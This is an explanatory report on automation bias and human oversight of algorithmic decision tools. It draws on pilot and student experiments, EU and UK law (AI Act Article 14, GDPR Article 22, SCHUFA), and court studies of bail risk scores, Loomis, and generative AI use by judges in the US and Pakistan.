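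The results for professional pilots are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When the researchers later compared pilots by how accountable they *felt*, those who felt more accountable did better. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors.

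The two reports probably describe the same pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more instruments, so comparing pilots by how accountable they felt doesn't show that an employer can reduce errors by making people feel accountable. The pilots may also have had little room to improve, since pilots are already held responsible for their flights.

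In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. The result fits the idea that accountability makes people check more where there are more errors to find. The study had only about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

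Decision support can also weaken people's feeling of responsibility, which seems to matter. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings calls this effect a "moral buffer", a distance between people and the consequences of their actions. It may have affected the students in Skitka's simulator who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility.

### How managers treat an override

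In a laboratory experiment, Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, from the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, studied what happens to people who use their own judgment instead of following AI advice (ResponseSource, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*). Decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Depending on the condition, the managers could see all the recommendations, one of them or none.

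Managers paid lower bonuses to people who had departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better outcome. Gaskell reports in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to do this when the decision turned out badly. Both accounts can be true if managers penalise all overrides somewhat and unsuccessful ones more.

The press release gives no sample size or amounts, so it is better evidence that the penalty exists than that it is large or small. Its claim that AI makes decisions worse in such organisations also goes further than a laboratory result can support. But the incentive is easy to understand, and it resembles that of the Canadian judges and lawyers who, to protect themselves, favoured risk tools they doubted.

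Managers may also penalise overrides because they compare the wrong numbers. The benefits clerk from the earlier example overrode the system 70 times in 1,000 cases. So did the colleague who gave up an answer only when the system was right. A manager who later learns the correct answers could draw up this table:

| | Right when following the system | Right when overriding it | System right in the overridden cases |
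|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 860 of 930 (92%) | 30 of 70 (43%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Colleague | 890 of 930 (96%) | 60 of 70 (86%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The fair way to judge overrides is to compare the person with the system in the *same* overridden cases. By that comparison, the clerk's overrides lost ten correct decisions and the colleague's added 50, so it would be a serious mistake to discourage the colleague's overrides. A manager who looks only at the two columns will want fewer overrides from both, because both people are right less often when they override the system than when they follow it. But most of the cases in which they followed the system were easy ones where they had agreed with it from the start.

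A manager who judges a single bad outcome has even less evidence. An override can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, just as a recommendation can. The researchers Gaskell quotes therefore recommend helping managers assess the reasons for an override and rewarding the quality of decisions rather than adherence to the AI. An organisation could also hide the recommendations from the manager who sets bonuses and show them to a separate auditor. The manager then can't penalise staff merely for disagreeing with the AI, and the organisation can still find out whether they override well.

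### Paying people to think

Bonuses for good decisions can increase or reduce reliance on a system. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues gave almost 1,500 people a price estimation task with algorithmic advice. Financial incentives consistently made people rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did. Experiments from 1986 and 1990 had found the opposite, apparently because incentives encouraged people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of following the algorithm.

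When an algorithm estimates prices better than people do, those who want to earn more are right to follow it. The problem arises when checking would add something but the person who does the checking gets too little of the benefit. *When Thinking Pays Off (2025)* presents a theoretical argument that such misaligned incentives push even perfectly rational, fully informed people towards over-reliance. It proposes paying people for independent decisions, which significantly reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 180 participants.

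If an employer pays staff for each override, they can earn money by rejecting good advice. Paying them for the accuracy of an answer they record before seeing the recommendation rewards them for assessing the case themselves, whether or not they then disagree with the recommendation. Recording an answer first takes longer, so the employer also has to lower their quota.

### The duty in Article 14

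The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and criminal justice, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of 27 July 2026, such a system must, "as appropriate and proportionate", enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. It must also enable them to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

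This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or both. Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, but it separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

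Together the two articles cover skill and permission well, and Article 14 partly covers information. They cover time only if "support" includes it. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or forbids managers from cutting someone's bonus for an override.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by their face. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because, in Skitka's simulator, pairs who worked as a crew made as many errors as people who worked alone.

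None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Why awareness is a weak remedy

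In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person gets, who does the work and what happens to someone who disagrees. They think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, but the requirement is not explicit.

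They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as simple notification, adding a paragraph to the manual that says people tend to over-rely on AI and doing nothing more. The evidence suggests that this would achieve little, since Vicente and Matute's general warning helped inconsistently and Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*, they argue that a provider should have to assess whether its measures work. Under this reading, evidence of automation bias could help prove a breach, which can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No court has yet decided whether this reading is correct.

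Even then, a claimant would have trouble proving the bias, because one wrong decision can also result from carelessness, a hard case or a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. Psychologists identify automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think re-creating those conditions for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check time stamps for signs of inattention. For example, if a clerk approved 40 refusals at intervals of 20 seconds, an expert could testify that the clerk had not read the files.

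The parties will often also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise, but a human overseer may still judge the result fair because inviting one more woman would have met the threshold. EU discrimination law, which also binds the overseer, has relied more on context than on statistics. It is hard to prove that an overseer was biased if nobody can establish what an unbiased one would have done.

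This problem of proof is serious, but less so for an organisation that plants errors with known answers. It can show how often its reviewers catch them without having to settle the right answer in a disputed case. However, it has to run the test before the dispute begins, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to do so. Laux and Ruschemeier describe empirical testing of each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will demand something so expensive for all high-risk systems. They propose that the technical standards under the Act should at least refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then change with the evidence and cover algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

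The Act's focus on a single bias could also cause overcorrection. A provider that wants to show it takes over-reliance seriously might fill the screen with warnings about the system, and staff might then reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human errors to a shift of power towards machines. That choice is defensible, but part of the harm falls on applicants who would have received a correct decision if staff had followed the advice.

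Article 14 may not apply to some systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider makes this assessment itself before the system goes on sale, even though automation bias can give the system more influence than the provider intended. However, the exception is unavailable for systems that profile individuals, so a tool that scores job applicants or borrowers would usually still count as high-risk.

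### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

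The word "solely" lets organisations easily avoid the rule by having someone sign. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is unclear how much human involvement the article requires, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder to exploit in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied scores and its customers decided whom to lend to.

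The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as the bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not do so because it did not know the method.

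The judgment gives more weight to who decides in practice than to who has formal authority. Laux and Ruschemeier read it as meaning that the score can be decisive even when the bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation whose trained overseers know about automation bias could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

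The court set no percentage threshold for "strongly", and the evidence before it resembled an agreement rate, which can mislead here as it did with the benefits clerk. A bank that investigates every applicant thoroughly might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because its findings usually agree with the score. Withholding the score at random from some loan officers would show how much it affects their decisions, though this test is unnecessary if the officers do nothing except read the score.

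The United Kingdom now has a different rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

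A mere signature therefore fails the test, but the statute sets no minimum time, skill or rate of disagreement. A clerk with 180 cases a day and two minutes for each would struggle to pass the test. The result is less clear for a clerk who reads a third of the files properly, because the involvement may be meaningful for those applicants and not for the rest. The statute refers to the taking of "the decision", which favours assessing each case rather than the office's average.

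In the EU, a significant decision that is solely automated is unlawful unless an exception applies. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. UK law restricts significant, solely automated decisions mainly where they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise the organisation may automate, but must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that a person made the decision, though the human intervention they later offer can fail for the same reasons as the original review.

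### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs impact to protect the driver, and in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) Elish argues that the operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish draws attention to the automation that had left them with little practice in flying by hand at altitude and then returned control to them in a crisis.

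*When Humans Collaborate with AI (2023)* reports four studies in which a human manager used an AI's initial appraisal to reach a judgment about medical triage, tax filing or student grades. Participants blamed the human more than the AI. That may be fair when the manager had the time and information to disagree, but it is much less fair to a clerk who could check only ten of 120 files.

Together with Cummings's moral buffer, this suggests that people may feel less responsible for a decision because a system advised them, while everyone else holds them more responsible because they signed. They would then lack the sense of responsibility that goes with careful checking, but could still be blamed when something goes wrong.

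An essay published by AIhub argues that Elish's account leaves out how the people around an automated system quietly correct it every day, and how the organisation credits the resulting reliability to the AI. If a clerk corrects three errors a day and the agency records only the final decisions, the system looks more accurate than it is, and the agency may conclude that the clerk has little to do.

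### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any objection to its system by pointing to the official who has the final say, instead of defending the system itself.

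In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give three reasons for human review: people can correct errors and discrimination, bear responsibility, and respond to circumstances that the system does not consider. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may over-rely on AI, lack time or know too little to challenge it, but write that the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least to regulators.

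The evidence is mixed on whether human review corrects errors. In Dane County, following the risk tool automatically would have tended to produce worse decisions than the judge's, so Green's claim is too broad if it means that people can't improve on an algorithm. But a typical reviewer lacks a judge's legal training and secure authority, and Vaccaro's review found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency therefore has to find out whether review corrects errors with its own staff and system.

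Elish's objection applies to the argument from responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues reason that a person can compensate a victim and be deterred by the prospect of liability, while an AI, which has no legal personality, can't do either. But the agency that set the caseload and the company that sold the system can also pay compensation and be deterred. Making them liable would not require a clerk to take the blame for other people's choices.

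The case for empathy is the strongest, because it depends on information the system lacks. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in assessments. The teacher talks to the student, discovers a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or difficulties at home, and can then offer an extended deadline or another form of assessment. A more accurate grading tool would not replace that conversation. But the teacher needs time to talk and permission to depart from the standard rule, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for including too little on how organisations should arrange oversight.

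Experiments have since supported Green's point about legitimacy. People generally regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review changes this. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority.

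Human review eliminated the overall difference in perceived fairness, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The difference disappeared among White and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a seriously flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

The experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed to people reading about it, so they can't establish that any court or agency exploits this reaction. A defendant might also judge a two-minute review of their own case more harshly than these readers did. But if the public is equally satisfied with careful and careless review, as the experiments suggest, public pressure won't push agencies to pay for careful review, which required more than twice as many clerks in the example above.

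Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review that case and approve or reject it. This would take time, and a test on a few dozen staff could miss problems that develop over months. But the agency would have to present a caseload, a rate of caught errors and a record of how managers treat overrides, which an outsider can check more easily than whether a clerk was aware of automation bias.

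## Courts and legal work

Judges are better protected than most users when they disagree with a decision-support system. They don't lose a bonus for overriding it, and the law often expects them to give reasons. Courts are also among the few workplaces where researchers have randomised whether the decision-maker sees the system's output.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, with no deposit required. In a trial that began in 2017, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk tool also used in Utah. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had the report, so the report could affect their later conduct only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891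 hearings from the trial, and the percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge without the report | Judge with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
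| Cash bail overall | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The report seems to have changed who had to pay, although the last row alone suggests that it had almost no effect. In one of the two rows above it, about 28 more people got cash bail than one would expect without the report, and in the other, about 21 fewer did. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the decrease could be.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether decisions improved. A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends or misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because people who got cash bail never had the chance to behave on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Let b be the share of people who would behave on a signature bond, which should be practically the same in both groups.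 Then

share given needless bail = b − share released who behave.

The researchers don't know b, but it cancels out when they subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 750 in each. Without the report, 600 of those released behave and 150 don't. With it, 610 behave and 140 don't. The report has prevented ten bad releases and ten needless bail orders, whatever the value of b.

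In the real trial, the report made no significant difference to the judge's errors. Any gain was bound to be small, because the report raised agreement with the tool by only about six cases in 100. But the decisions that changed were not, on average, better. The tool's recommendations also tended to be harsher than the judge's own decisions. When the two differed in cases where the judge had not seen the report, the tool recommended bail in 195 cases and release in 89.

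### Utah and other American courts

The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 first arrests in the analysis, and the judges had less information because they decided from a file without a hearing. The report made these judges more lenient. Among people for whom the tool recommended simple release, judges released 20% without the report and 28% with it, according to Imai and colleagues' counts. Among everyone else, the release rate barely changed (15% without the report and 16% with it).

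The Utah judges became more lenient, but a judge who feared blame only for releasing people against advice would have become harsher. The judges may have learned from the report that some defendants were less risky than they looked, or they may have welcomed a document to point to if a release went wrong. The trial can't separate these explanations. Judges who saw a recommendation for release still required cash bail in 72% of those cases.

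The judge may have based some of these overrides on real information. In the group without the report, 14.0% of people who got cash bail despite a recommendation for release were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom the judge released as the tool recommended. But bail itself can change people's behavior, so Imai and colleagues caution against judging decisions by raw rearrest rates.

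Results from other places vary. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2024) reviews a trial of the PSA in Polk County, Iowa, in which judges more often decided against money bail but also more often set high bonds. Rearrests didn't change. After Travis County, Texas, introduced a risk tool, judges required money bail less often and detained fewer people, as the county had intended.

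### Which overrides help

Virginia has given sentencing judges a risk score since the early 2000s, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score affected individual sentences but did not lower the overall rate of imprisonment, because judges so often departed from it. Its influence faded over time. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

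When the judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to be more lenient towards young, married and employed defendants, and harsher towards Black defendants. Race is not a sound reason to override the tool, but youth may be. Youth raises a person's predicted risk, yet many judges also see it as a reason for mercy, which a risk score doesn't measure.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges who received similar defendants. A 2023 working-paper version reported that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

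To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misbehavior. The study covered only 62 judges, so these differences are only suggestive. Still, they give courts a reason to examine each judge's overrides separately instead of encouraging or discouraging overrides in general.

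### Is there no over-reliance in court?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges, and that Virginia's experience should calm fears of automation bias. They are right that judges have not simply handed their decisions to risk tools. (They report that Dane County judges with the PSA followed it 70% of the time, which is actually the rate at which judges without it happened to agree. The correct figure is 75.5%, but their conclusion survives the correction.)

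The conclusion depends heavily on which tools researchers have tested. Most are simple statistical formulas, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one modern machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A standard measure of such tools is how often a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than one who doesn't. For six pretrial tools, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges may have ignored the tools' advice because it wasn't very good.

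Better advice might be harder for judges to ignore, since they would have more reason to follow it and less reason to keep checking it. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a stronger model on past bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. They also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

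Averages can also hide deference in particular cases. Suppose a report leads a judge to adopt its recommendation without thinking in ten cases out of 100, and to reject it out of annoyance in four others. Agreement rises by six points, as it did in both trials, but the tool has changed 14 decisions. Neither trial recorded judges' provisional decisions before they saw the report, so neither can show how often judges gave up a correct view for a wrong recommendation.

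Judges also take shortcuts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. A risk score may have had little influence because judges already had a quicker way to decide.

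The field evidence therefore suggests that American judges don't defer wholesale to simple risk scores. It doesn't rule out that they defer in a minority of cases, or that they would defer to a system that writes persuasive reasons.

### *State v. Loomis*

A defendant needs to know what influenced his own sentence, and an average doesn't show that. Eric Loomis raised this problem after a Wisconsin judge sent him to prison. The judge had a report from COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier, and mentioned Loomis's high risk when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the report violated his right to a fair process, partly because the company that owned COMPAS kept its formula secret and he could not challenge the score.

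In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand but limited how judges may use the tool. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in a sentence. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that:

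- the company's trade secrets prevent anyone from seeing how COMPAS weighs its factors
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- some studies raise the question of whether it disproportionately classes minority offenders as high-risk
- its users must keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

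These cautions are more specific than a notice that AI can be wrong, but like any fixed warning, they don't show whether a particular defendant's score is misleading. Requiring judges to give independent reasons demands more of them, but a judge can write those reasons after already deciding on the basis of the score.

The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Nobody could check that claim, because he had not recorded a sentence before reading the score.

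### What federal judges do with generative AI

Judges can use generative AI to find law, sort evidence and write, so it can influence a case long before sentencing. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of American federal judges about their use of AI in late 2025. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 112 replied, and more than 60% of those had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Only 22.4% used it daily or weekly, and over a third had never used any of the tools listed in the survey for work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Legal research was the most common use.

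Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that a random sample gives a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. Random sampling prevents researchers from choosing only enthusiasts, but enthusiasts may still be more likely to reply. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, the share of users in the full sample would be about 13%. That is very unlikely, but the survey is better evidence that AI use is common than that it exceeds 60%.

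Judges describe very different ways of working in Wu (2026), *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has AI produce a timeline from the filings, a task that would take a clerk up to an hour. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft a ruling after he has decided. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, describes asking a tool whether the law supports the parties' arguments, and starting from a draft and adding facts and case law. All the judges Wu interviewed about drafting said that AI doesn't decide their cases.

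Judges who decide a case before asking for a draft can check the draft against their own view, but judges who start from a draft may form their view by reading it.

In 2025, two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, issued rulings containing AI errors, including nonexistent cases and invented quotations. The judges, who attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern, had signed the rulings without catching them. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges corrected them. The lawyers could do this only because the errors appeared in text they could read.

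### The Pakistan experiment

The largest experiment with generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomised 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to the assistant | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the assistant in judicial work |
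| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The assistant, JudgeGPT, used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For each question it searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws, gave the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cited them in footnotes. The targeted training, six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments, taught judges to watch for invented citations and to check answers against the source.

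Judges with targeted training submitted about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those with general training submitted about 25 more. Targeted training also shifted judges' prompts towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect.

The main result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges belonged to the first class with targeted training. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than one with no such judges, a gain of 6.3% over the average.

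That gain looks too large for the tool alone to explain. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have resolved nearly a third more cases than before. At the average participant's rate of 115 cases a month, that is over 300 extra cases in nine months. Yet trained judges sent the assistant only about 200 prompts each over a similar period. The researchers found little sign that help had spread to the control judges.

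Another possible explanation is that the districts differed. Researchers randomised the judges who had enrolled, but enrolment was voluntary, so the number of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had signed up. Mehmood and colleagues report that districts with more and less exposure looked similar beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. They also have only one year of results after the rollout. The assistant may well have saved time, but how much is uncertain.

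The chat logs give more direct evidence of who was deciding. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. The researchers call this "substantive AI delegation". These prompts show that judges sometimes asked the model to do work that formal authority is supposed to reserve for them, though they don't prove that the judges adopted its answers.

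### Why appeals can't show steering

Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether the quality of decisions fell. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly as exposure to the assistant rose. A typical difference in exposure between districts was associated with a drop of less than 1% of the average appeal rate. This is some evidence that judges were not rushing out obviously bad decisions, but it can't show whether the assistant changed who won.

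Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and 2% of the losing parties appeal, making 20 appeals. Using an AI assistant then changes the result in 100 cases, half in favour of plaintiffs and half in favour of defendants. There are still 1,000 losing parties. If they are equally willing to appeal, there are still 20 appeals, so the appeal rate stays the same even though a tenth of the judgments have changed.

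People also decide whether to appeal partly by reading the judgment. If AI makes a wrong decision sound well reasoned, the loser may give up. Poor litigants may not appeal even an obvious mistake. Reversals by a higher court would be more informative than appeals, but the researchers say it may take years to observe enough of them.

The quality of the writing held up. A language model compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training, and rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for the targeted-training group and 42% for the control group. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers' choices matched each other. However, the evaluator was a GPT model assessing text that another GPT model had helped to write, so it may be biased towards a familiar style. Clear writing also doesn't show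 that the right party won.

A court could test whether drafts steer judges by giving them files from closed cases with a draft attached and randomising which side the draft favours. If judges rule for the plaintiff in 60% of cases when the draft favours the plaintiff and in 45% when it favours the defendant, the choice of draft changes the outcome in at least 15 cases in 100.

### Default judgments

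Default judgments are an especially hard test of review because the defendant is absent. A court can order someone to pay a debt if they never respond to the lawsuit, and in Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over debts respond. Court staff, who have about four minutes per case, are then the only people who might notice that a claim is too old or that the company suing doesn't own the debt.

For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled against the debtor. A major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4% of cases, the amount should have been lower in 10%, and the company suing should have had to correct its papers first in 32%. These errors occurred under human review without AI, which makes it hard to defend the existing process as the safe choice.

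Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to passages in the file. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, half of the students with the assistant and half without. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The table gives approximate counts for the five requirements with any defects, calculated from the reported rates for 204 reviews in each group.

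| Requirement | Defects | Caught without / with AI | Sound items rejected without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 / 31 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 9 |
| Amount consistent with the complaint | 18 | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 / 12 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 / 75 | 128 / 70 |

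Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant wrongly rejected 58 fewer sound items and caught eight more defects, six of them in a single requirement. Fewer false alarms help the court and the companies that sue at least as much as they help debtors. Of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to prevent a judgment, students caught eight without AI and nine with it.

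Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on items that unaided students had got right, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost this way. On most requirements they did better than both the unaided students and the assistant alone, a result that few experiments in Vaccaro's review had found. A likely reason is that checking a quoted payment date takes much less time than finding it in about 55 pages.

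Court staff may do less well than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, and could submit whenever they chose. Based on the reported savings, students with the assistant needed a little over four minutes for the seven requirements, slightly more than staff have on average. The students also used the assistant for only one session, which is too short for habits to form. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the citations.

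### How a summary settles an issue

Nielsen and colleagues tested AI that helps people read legal documents rather than make decisions. They had 206 law students answer questions about three legal complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims. Students saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the complaint, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students with both were faster than those without help but slower than those with highlighting alone.

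The result favours highlighting, which leaves the whole document in view. But it provides little evidence that summaries are safe, because Nielsen and colleagues used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. Of the 100 summaries they chose from, 58 met that standard. The students also had the full complaint beside the summary and had to answer detailed questions about it, whereas a busy judge might read only the summary.

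Even an approved summary can favour one side. One of the three in the experiment began, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". The plaintiff alleged this, and the court had to decide whether it was true. Readers who know they are reading a summary of a complaint can supply the missing "allegedly", but in a summary of the whole case, the same wording would present one party's claim as a finding.

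Omissions in an AI summary are harder to notice than errors. In a hypothetical eviction case, the tenant writes on page 14 of her reply that the landlord accepted rent after telling her to leave. In many places that can defeat the eviction. The AI summary includes only that she owes two months' rent, that she received notice and that the deadline has passed. Each statement is true and links to the right page. The judge checks all three links, finds no error and grants the eviction without considering whether the landlord gave up the right to it.

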